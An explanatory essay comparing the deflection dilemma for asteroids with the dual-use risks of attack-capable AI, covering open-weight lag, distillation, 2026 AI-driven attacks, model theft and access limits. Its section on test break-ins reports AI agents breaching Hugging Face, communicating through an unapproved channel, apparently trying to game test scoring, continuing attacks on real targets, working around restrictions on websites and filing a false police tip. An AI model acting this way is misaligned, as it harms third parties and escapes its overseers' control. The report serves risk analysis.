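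The remaining benefit of destroying the stocks is that the virus could no longer escape from those two laboratories. Keeping them now only saves researchers the time of remaking the virus before they test a new drug. In an outbreak, however, people would most urgently need vaccines and drugs, which take years to develop and don't contain the smallpox virus. Governments can stockpile those whatever they decide about the virus.

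### A head start for defenders

AI developers argue instead that if a leading company develops an attack-capable model first, it can let defenders use it before others catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this interval "preparation time". Project Glasswing was based on this idea. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that trusted defenders could use to find and fix flaws.

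The length of the head start depends on who is catching up. It is easiest to measure against open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, and simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result with other tests.

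Two later measurements fall on either side of these figures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's index of cyber skill to test the next version, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much shorter lag in general ability for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag | Source |
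|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber skill | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, not cyber | 64 days at release | Raschka |

The tests differ too much to show whether the gap is still closing. The gap also grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Defenders should plan around the shorter figure, because they had only 64 days before the open model arrived.

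A lag in months can also hide a large difference in skill. In July the two governments' institutes jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models could exploit about 20 of 41 browser flaws to run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. Yet Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company.

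Companies have repaired their own code much faster than volunteer maintainers have patched open-source software. A head start of four to seven months is therefore useful to organisations with security staff, but too short for many volunteer projects. Publishing a repair can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

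Some people doubt that the head start prevented much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign of disaster. After the wave of serious flaws in October, Lambert (2026) largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted that he was nervous about it. His evidence could mean either that the danger was always smaller than people feared or that defenders had used the months before GLM-5.3 to fix the flaws that would have done the most damage.

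### Distillation

Developers who are behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can cost much less than developing the same skills independently. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to improve Kimi K3.

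If the accusation is true, it may explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer copying the public model's answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but very few exploits. The Decoder suggests this explanation but has no direct evidence for it. Kimi K3 might also have done badly because exploits are hard and Moonshot had trained it less on them.

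Even if the explanation is right, filters would only slow the spread of attack skills, because they let through the general programming ability that those skills build on. Keeping a model private protects the lead better, since outsiders can't train on its answers. But a company that sells its best programming model to the public gives competitors that are behind it answers to train on, even if it reserves the attack skills for vetted defenders.

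### When building first buys time

The lag measures how long defenders have the capability before others do, but not how much sooner others get it because someone built it first. Suppose attackers would have reached a certain level of skill on their own in 18 months. A leading laboratory reaches it today, and by copying its methods and outputs the attackers get there in six months. Defenders gain six months with a powerful tool, but attacks at that level begin a year earlier. Defenders could have used that year to patch old systems and rewrite risky code with safer tools. Building the model first helps them only if they can achieve more in six months with it than in 18 months without it.

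Nobody has measured this effect, and it probably differs between laboratories. A laboratory speeds attackers up very little if its rivals are about to reach the same level. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber skill from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so if Anthropic alone had held back, it would probably have delayed attackers only a little. A laboratory far ahead of everyone else speeds attackers up more, because it shows followers what is possible and may provide the outputs they train on.

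Building first is most likely to give defenders more time to prepare when rivals are already close, the developer can keep the model and its outputs away from attackers, and defenders can install fixes within a few months. It is most likely to leave everyone less time when a developer well ahead of its rivals releases the model widely, or when thieves copy it before defenders have done much with it.

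Waiting for a warning is harder than it is with asteroids. Regular tests of open-weight models work somewhat like a telescope survey, since they show when freely available models are approaching a dangerous level, but they cannot reveal what a government or criminal group is developing in secret. A laboratory that waited until an open-weight model reached that level would be too late to give defenders a head start. It would have to begin while open models were still months behind, and the developers of those models might make some of their progress by copying laboratories that had not waited.

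## Whether asteroid deflection could be turned into a weapon

The deflection dilemma is part of the case for waiting. Stopping a natural impact requires equipment that can move asteroids, but someone could use that equipment to cause an impact deliberately.

### From a proposed weapon to a warning

The idea began as a proposal for a weapon in Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox's 1964 book *Islands in Space*, which suggested capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide to use as a "planetoid bomb". The political scientist Daniel Deudney describes their plan in Open Forum's *Planet wars* (2022). Cole and Cox thought the impact would destroy whole countries but would still be better than a general nuclear war, because there would be no fallout. Bringing the asteroid down would take at least several hours, so an enemy would not fear a surprise attack. They also believed that nobody could stop it even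 with several days' notice, and that the victims might mistake it for a natural disaster and not retaliate. These advantages conflict, because an enemy would have to know about the weapon to be deterred by it, and would then be unlikely to mistake the impact for a natural disaster.

Carl Sagan warned in a 1992 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that asteroid deflection could be turned into a weapon. Two years later, Alan Harris, Gregory Canavan, Sagan and Ostro described the problem in a book chapter, *The Deflection Dilemma*, and Sagan and Ostro (1994) raised it in *Nature* in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*. Canavan worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that had held a three-day workshop on intercepting asteroids. Sagan and Ostro complained that the workshop had produced no clear statement, even in passing, that the technology might be dangerous.

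Morrison's *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller* retells a story Sagan told the general public about Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily. The citizens drained a marsh to improve their health, but the marsh had also kept out their enemies, who then destroyed the city.

### The argument in steps

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto a collision course.
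2. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it.
3. Opportunities to misuse the equipment therefore come much more often than the need for it.
4. Sooner or later, someone who controls the equipment might want to misuse it.

If all four are true, building the equipment long before anyone needs it could cause more impacts than it prevents.

The claim about near misses follows from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a disc that reaches as far as the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of Earth's disc. For every asteroid that hits Earth, roughly 3,600 pass closer than the Moon. Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) used the same figure in *Space Weapons Earth Wars*, a study for the research organisation RAND, and concluded that an attacker who could divert asteroids from that distance would find a suitable one every few weeks or months, though most would be fairly small.

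Opportunities with kilometre-wide asteroids are rarer. Of the 100 or so that astronomers knew in 1994, Sagan and Ostro expected only about one a century to come close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. One of the best candidates was 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could turn into an impactor in 2070. Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way for a "small number of nuclear weapons" to destroy civilisation. Astronomers now know of nearly nine times as many asteroids of this size. That makes a surprise natural impact less likely, but by the same proportion it would also give an attacker an opportunity about every 11 years.

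The claim that anyone who can deflect an asteroid can also aim one is weaker. Sagan and Ostro conceded that aiming is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Their own example suggests a larger gap. It involves 60 megatons, which is 600 times the yield of the device that Dearborn and colleagues simulated for gently moving a kilometre-wide rubble pile.

An attacker could use a smaller push on an asteroid that would already pass very close to Earth, but fewer asteroids come that close. The push needed grows in proportion to the miss distance, while the number of candidates grows with its square. Suppose equipment can shift an asteroid by 15,000 kilometres, which the National Research Council took as a safe margin. With the same lead time, it could make an asteroid hit Earth only if the asteroid would otherwise pass within about 15,000 kilometres of the surface. Roughly ten asteroids pass within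 that distance for every one that hits.

But an attacker can start early. Equipment strong enough to protect Earth with one year's warning could shift an asteroid about ten times as far by pushing it ten years before it passed Earth, and about 600 asteroids pass within that distance for every one that hits. This rough estimate ignores Earth's gravity and the direction of the push, but it suggests that the dilemma is most serious for equipment built to deal with asteroids discovered late, which is the purpose most supporters of nuclear devices have in mind.

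The last step is about motives. Sagan and Ostro imagined a religious fanatic, a victim of ethnic violence bent on revenge, or careless technicians. They also noted that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in early 1945. His order shows that a leader can want such destruction, but an asteroid would have been a poor tool for it, because he died within weeks or months and an asteroid chosen then would almost certainly not have arrived in time.

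### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, published by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, collects the main replies. It argues that Sagan overstated the danger, partly because a defender can send the asteroid anywhere except Earth, while an attacker has to hit Earth. RAND calculated that a 1 percent error in the change of the asteroid's speed could move the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres. To land the asteroid within kilometres of a target, an attacker would have to control the change to 1 part in 100,000, about the accuracy of a simple ballistic missile.

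Nuclear explosions are probably too imprecise to aim an asteroid at a target, because nobody knows exactly how much energy a device will release or how the asteroid will respond. The attacker RAND describes would instead put a machine on the asteroid to throw a kilogram of its material into space every few seconds, at 1 kilometre per second. Even a small asteroid would take tens of thousands of shots, and one bad shot could noticeably move the point of impact. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that nuclear explosions might be the best deflection method to develop, because they can knock an asteroid off course but can't aim it at a particular country.

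That reasoning holds for a government that wants to destroy one enemy and survive, but less well for someone who wants a global catastrophe and doesn't care where the asteroid lands. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so on RAND's figures an attacker who aimed at the centre could be off by about 6 percent and still hit the planet. Several smaller explosions, with measurements after each one, might achieve that accuracy. Sagan and Ostro recommended this procedure for defence because a single large explosion is too unpredictable.

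An asteroid would also be a slow weapon. RAND estimated that at least months would pass between the decision to use one and the impact. In that time the victim could defeat the attacker, or the attacker's government could fall or change its mind. This makes an asteroid nearly useless for threatening anyone during a war. The delay would matter less to a group that only wanted destruction, but it would have to stay in control of its equipment throughout.

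Other governments would probably notice an attempt to turn an asteroid into a weapon. Founders Pledge expects both sides to know about any asteroid large enough for a destructive attack. Astronomers have found nearly all kilometre-wide asteroids, so the assumption is good at that size, but it is poor for asteroids just over 140 metres wide, most of which are still undiscovered. RAND cites 1996 JA1, thought to be over 100 metres wide, which astronomers first saw four days before its closest approach. Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and suggested that an attacker might hide the flashes behind the asteroid.

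If defenders notice in time, they could push the asteroid away again. Founders Pledge considers this one of the two most important replies, along with the slowness of such an attack. But it assumes that defenders have their own deflection equipment. If only one state had it, nobody else could undo an attack by that state. The reply is therefore partly an argument for several states to have the equipment, which Sagan and Ostro called "wildly unrealistic" as a safeguard. The reply also fails if defenders notice too late. RAND thought that in the last few days before impact, a nuclear weapon might be the only way to divert or break up even a modest asteroid, and that the pieces could spread the damage over a larger area.

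Almost anyone who could use an asteroid as a weapon could do comparable harm more easily. RAND estimated that the necessary industry in space would cost at least ten times as much as a nuclear weapons programme, and noted that chemical and biological weapons are cheaper still. It concluded that asteroid weapons would probably remain "safely in the realm of science fiction". The cost estimate is for a country without nuclear weapons that has to build the rock-throwing machine. A nuclear-armed state with good rockets could use nuclear explosions instead and spend far less, but it would already have a faster way to destroy cities. The main exception is a leader who wants to do more harm than the country's whole arsenal could.

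These replies suggest that a deliberate asteroid attack is very improbable, but so is a natural impact. By the earlier figures, the chance that an undiscovered asteroid over a kilometre wide will hit Earth is about 1 in 11 million a year. No one has shown that misuse would be rarer than that if the equipment existed. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely and still thinks it may be the bigger risk. The replies are enough to reject Sagan and Ostro's confidence that the risk of misuse is "probably much higher" than the natural risk, but not to show that it is lower.

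Interfering with a real defence would be easier than steering a harmless asteroid into Earth. If an asteroid were already on course to hit, a terrorist group could disable the spacecraft sent to deflect it and make demands, without having to aim anything. Founders Pledge describes this scenario and notes that it could arise only in the rare years when there was an asteroid to stop. A mistake could also cause harm. According to research reported in Gizmodo's *Here’s How to Deflect a Dangerous Asteroid Without It Totally Backfiring*, a spacecraft that hits the wrong spot might only postpone the collision. Deflection missions therefore need secure controls and careful surveys of the asteroid, whether or not anyone would want to use an asteroid as a weapon.

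### If people settle space

Some of the replies depend on everyone living on the same planet. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, Deudney (2023) accepts that a group on Earth would have little reason to attack another with a large asteroid, since the climate damage would make the attack an indirect form of suicide. A colony on Mars would not suffer that damage. Deudney also expects asteroid mining to require moving asteroids routinely and very precisely. Miners would then have most of the skill that an attacker now lacks, and a hostile change of course might look like ordinary mining work.

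Founders Pledge agrees that the risk could rise but still thinks asteroids would be poor weapons. Even an asteroid moving at about 390,000 kilometres per hour would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. A civilisation that could accelerate asteroids to that speed could probably build beam weapons, which would leave much less time to respond. Founders Pledge also doubts that colonists would treat all of Earth as one enemy or want to ruin a planet whose resources they could use.

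Both sides are guessing about societies that don't exist. Deudney's point about mining is more useful for now because it identifies a change governments could watch for. A few spacecraft built to push asteroids away would add little to the danger he describes, but an industry that regularly brought asteroids near Earth would add much more. He wants the leading spacefaring states to conduct all deflection tests together.

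### Nuclear explosives are a separate danger

The deflection dilemma is separate from the worry that planetary defence would spread nuclear explosives or make them seem more legitimate, though people often merge the two. A nuclear device kept for asteroids could destroy a city without anyone moving an asteroid. It therefore raises both problems, whereas a kinetic impactor raises only the deflection dilemma.

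Treating the danger of someone steering an asteroid into Earth and the danger of nuclear explosives as one problem can lead to bad advice, because a method that reduces one danger may increase the other. Ord's argument favours nuclear explosions because they are hard to aim. Someone who mainly fears nuclear war would prefer ion beams or gravity tractors, which contain no explosives but give finer control over the asteroid's path. Very weak methods may be the best compromise when there is time to use them, since they could direct an asteroid into Earth only if it was already going to pass close.

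Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, publicly supported developing and testing defences against asteroids, including nuclear ones. According to Morrison, who knew both men, Teller saw the threat of impacts as a reason to build bigger nuclear bombs, while Sagan saw it as a reason to explore space. Teller and Sagan agreed that a survey should come first.

The nuclear danger deserves more attention today than the danger of a redirected asteroid. States already know how to deliver a nuclear explosive to a city, but nobody has demonstrated the skills needed to turn an asteroid into a weapon.

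### A test for other dual-use capabilities

The replies about asteroids suggest five questions to ask about any capability that could both protect and harm:

1. How much more skill or equipment does misuse require than protection?
2. Would other people notice someone preparing to misuse it?
3. How quickly would misuse cause harm?
4. Could defenders stop the harm or reverse it?
5. Do the people who might misuse it already have easier ways to do the same harm?

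The answers for an asteroid and for a nuclear device are very different:

| | Steering an asteroid into Earth | Using a nuclear device on a city |
|---|---|---|
| Extra skill | Much finer control, especially to hit one country | Little, for a state with missiles |
| Visibility | Probably high for large asteroids, lower for small ones | Low until launch |
| Speed | Months or years | Minutes or hours |
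| Reversibility | Good, if others have the equipment and enough time | Almost none after the explosion |
| Easier options | Yes, for nearly everyone | Yes for states with other warheads, often no for anyone else |

The answer to the last question determines whether the capability adds to the danger. Even a fast, invisible and irreversible weapon adds little danger if everyone who might misuse it already has an equivalent. The answer depends on who gets access, because a capability that adds almost nothing in the hands of a nuclear-armed state could add a great deal in the hands of a terrorist group. None of the five questions measures how much damage misuse would do, so that needs a separate estimate.

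AI that can carry out cyberattacks poses a greater risk of misuse than asteroid deflection does. Misusing it takes little extra skill, because finding a software flaw to repair is much the same work as finding one to exploit. A company can watch for abuse on its own computers, but not in private copies of open-weight models. An attack can take minutes or hours. Defenders can then patch the flaw and restore damaged files from backups, but they can't recover stolen secrets. Skilled intruders have other ways to attack, so the model helps unskilled people most.

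## Misuse, theft and accidents with attack-capable AI

The premise about added harm is harder to judge for attack-capable AI than for asteroid deflection, because both attackers and defenders already use such AI. Thieves might also steal a model from its developer, or the model might break into someone's systems during what was meant to be only a test.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

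The offence-defence balance compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend. Political scientists devised the idea to judge how likely states were to fight, since a technology that helps defenders more than attackers gives everyone less reason to attack. A common rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers have the advantage in computer networks (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*), although many people believe they do.

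The balance between attack and defence is hard to assess because people measure it in different ways. A country might spend far more on defence than its attackers spend on attacking, which suggests that attackers have the advantage, yet suffer little lasting damage, which suggests the opposite. Lohn therefore thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI shifts the balance than where the balance stands. Assessing the premise about added harm likewise means comparing a world with the capability to a world without it.

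Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and they need to succeed only once. Defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them and can put several barriers in an intruder's way. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so there is no single answer to which side it will help.

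*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do routine work on a large scale and respond to attacks as they happened. But it warns that this could change, partly because the strongest models are expensive to run. Suppose a thorough AI search costs $5,000 per program. A company would need $5 million to check all 1,000 of its programs, while an attacker could spend $5,000 to search one.

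The cost argument is weaker for software that many organisations share. One good search for flaws in Linux can protect everyone who installs the resulting fixes, and an attacker doesn't know in advance which program has a useful flaw. The argument applies better to programs and settings that only one company uses, because nobody else will pay to check them.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in September. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try again when one fails. A defender's AI works on live systems, often without a clear sign that it has succeeded, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes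 that a person has to weigh each defensive action, which removes much of AI's speed advantage.

The FBI, by contrast, advises organisations to automate some defences, such as cancelling stolen passwords and cutting off infected machines, and to have staff review the results afterwards. The two positions may be closer than they look, because the NCSC, in its guidance on automation, asks how easily a defender can reverse an action. Reconnecting a machine is usually easier than recovering from a bad change to a hospital's main database. Defenders can probably use AI at full speed for some tasks well before they can trust it with all of them.

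### The time between a fix and its installation

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can write an exploit and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. AI shortens the time attackers need to write one, as Lee's results with Firefox show.

Suppose a company installs each fix 14 days after publication, and attackers need 10 days to build an exploit from it. The company is exposed for 4 days per fix, or 40 days in a year with 10 serious fixes. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the number of fixes rises to 30, the total becomes 30 × 13, or 390 days. To get back to 40, the company would have to install each fix in a little over two days.

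These numbers are invented, but the number of fixes is rising. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession, The Record reports. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

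Lohn and his colleague Jessica Ji argue in *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that the hard part is making sure patches work and installing them without causing problems. Power and water systems are often understaffed and have to run continuously, so their operators can't restart everything whenever a fix arrives.

The extra exposure should be temporary if AI finds old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Each installed fix removes a flaw for good, and AI can check new code before it is released. Attack-capable AI could therefore make organisations less safe for a few years and safer afterwards. Whether the later gain is worth the earlier harm depends partly on how badly attackers exploit the flaws during those years. There is some evidence on this from the autumn of 2026.

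### Attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software, intended for red teams, that lets an AI model carry out many steps of a break-in by itself. They ran it with cheap open models or with commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers.

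The best numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to early October.

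This is strong evidence that reported break-ins increased, but weaker evidence that AI caused the increase. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the break-ins "are thought" to have involved AI. One attack on a cloud provider can also lead several customers to file reports, so the number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. On the other hand, the figures exclude banks and telecommunications firms. The PHP emergency probably doesn't explain the rise, because the count ended on October 16, a day before the earliest attempted attack that Amazon traced.

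The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on December 5 of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that a presidential order requires the FBI to write "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence". CISA, a US agency that helps protect civilian networks, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

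Both the British and the American warnings mention ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing (the authorised attacks that red teams carry out). Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert saying that criminals and others had misused the tool since at least August. Some intruders went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours. Attackers who used it on South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

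Criminals had adopted ARTEX, a published tool that defenders could use. The developer took it down in October after learning of the misuse, but other people had already copied and modified it, and a commercial version was available. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

The harm ARTEX added is harder to estimate because many of the same attackers could have used one of the five similar tools the NCSC named. Each developer can therefore say, perhaps correctly, that withholding its own tool would have made little difference. But the tools together made attacks cheaper, as did the models that run them. So the premise about added harm can look true for each developer and still be false for the industry as a whole.

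The NCSC said that attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their goals. Current tools are also easy to detect because they generate so much activity, although later ones may be quieter.

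This finding weakens the claim that defenders need AI as strong as the attackers' AI, since ordinary precautions would have stopped most of these attacks. Security agencies have recommended these precautions for years, but many organisations still don't take them, often because they have no security staff. A school that loses its pupils' records still suffers a real loss, even if better security would have prevented it. The FBI also sees a defensive use for the technology and recommends automated testing so that organisations can find routes into their networks before attackers do.

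### What happened to EternalBlue

Customers could misuse the capability, but a thief could also take it from an owner who never meant to share it. The best-known example of such a theft is EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency wrote after finding a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. According to press accounts, the agency used the exploit for spying for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

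Someone then obtained the exploit. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On May 12 attackers launched WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

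Microsoft's fix was almost two months old by then. Most victims either had not installed it or used versions of Windows so old that Microsoft had not offered them one. In June attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Harm on this scale required both the theft and the slow installation of the fix.

The history of EternalBlue shows that a capable and secretive agency can lose a weapon to people who may not share its purposes. It doesn't show that defensive programmes are careless, because EternalBlue was a spying tool. A stolen AI model could be worse in one respect. An exploit stops working on every computer that has the fix, but a thief could use a model to look for new flaws after each fix.

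Other differences make theft of a model less dangerous. A frontier model's parameters take up far more storage than an exploit, so copying them is easier to notice, and running them requires expensive machines, while an exploit runs on an ordinary computer. A stolen model also loses its advantage as freely available ones improve. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, the thief's lead over other attackers lasts about that long, but defenders were supposed to have the model to themselves during that time.

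Laboratories have tightened their security partly for this reason. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which includes measures to make the parameters harder to steal. The standard also limits how the model can be used. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude 4 You*, those limits were prompted by the danger of the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking. Anthropic designed the security standard to resist criminals and most other attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

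RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* described 38 ways of stealing a model's parameters and five levels of protection. According to the study, no company could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand the best-resourced state operations. Laboratories may have improved since then, but outsiders can't easily check. Customers' safety records are weak evidence about this risk, because a state that stole a model for spying would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

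### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible.

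Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had breached Hugging Face's systems. The company had lowered the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

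METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, it found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, though OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, and no person wanted to harm Hugging Face.

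OpenAI argued afterwards that models with these skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and see how several flaws combine, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face repaired the weaknesses the agents had used, but a test with its permission could have found them without the break-in, so the repairs don't count as a benefit of the accident.

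Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on July 30 that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had instructions to attack what was supposed to be a practice target.

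The models may have attacked real computers because they treated them as part of a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise, never hid what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for red teams than for most customers, because red teams routinely give such instructions.

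In October Anthropic published a broader review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

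Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin notes that in most of the companies' cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Many of these accidents therefore did not require exceptional hacking skill, and a laboratory that gave up advanced attack capability could still have some of them. The false police tip required no hacking. Not all of this harm should be attributed to attack-capable AI.

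The accidents are still important evidence, because they involved four leading companies within a few months, and at least two of them thought they had isolated the models. The proposal by Zhuo and colleagues to train attacking agents in closed networks depends on those networks staying closed. The known damage was small, but that is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do after a similar failure. Laboratories also have to test attack skills to find out how dangerous a model is, so some of the risk comes from safety work.

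### What limits on access achieve

During the July break-in, Hugging Face's defenders first tried to use a model from a leading American laboratory, but its safeguards blocked their work, according to Fortune (2026). They turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

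Verification is meant to give such defenders more help than strangers get, but Hugging Face was verified only after the attack. It had AI experts who could quickly set up another model, whereas a small hospital under attack would probably have neither the experts nor an approved account. Laboratories could reduce this problem by approving hospitals, schools and volunteer maintainers before they need help, or by offering emergency access through the security firms that respond to break-ins.

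Delangue wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Open models come closest to providing it, and one of them helped his company. But the NCSC found that attackers also use cheap open models, and nobody can check the identity of everyone who downloads one. Verifying users' identities does not exclude every attacker either. The NCSC describes illegal resellers through whom criminals can reach commercial models using other people's accounts, though those accounts may not have included the most permissive versions.

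Filters screen requests by their content, regardless of who sends them. Anthropic's strictest filters stopped most complete attacks in its tests of Opus 5.5. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Unlike a refusal, this still gives an answer to a defender whose request looks suspicious, while an attacker gets less capable help. But the defender may need the stronger model for that request.

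Even an accurate filter can block many more defenders than attackers. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It would flag about 2,000 legitimate requests, or about 21 for every malicious one it caught. Loosening the filter would help those defenders but let more attacks through. Verifying who is asking would help more than slightly improving the filter, which is a good reason to combine the two.

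Delayed release gives defenders a head start, but Ji and Lohn argue that blocking access "can only ever be a temporary solution". They would put more effort into measuring how exposed organisations are, testing how systems perform under attack and shortening recovery times. Defenders without early access have to prepare during the delay without the model's help, and they include many of the organisations slowest to install fixes.

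Keeping a model entirely inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but thieves may still steal it and staff may still lose control of it. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. Outside defenders also get nothing from an internal model unless the company searches their software for them, as Anthropic does for open-source projects. OpenAI has tightened the security of its testing environment and says this will slow its research, a drawback that applies even when nobody outside has access to the model.

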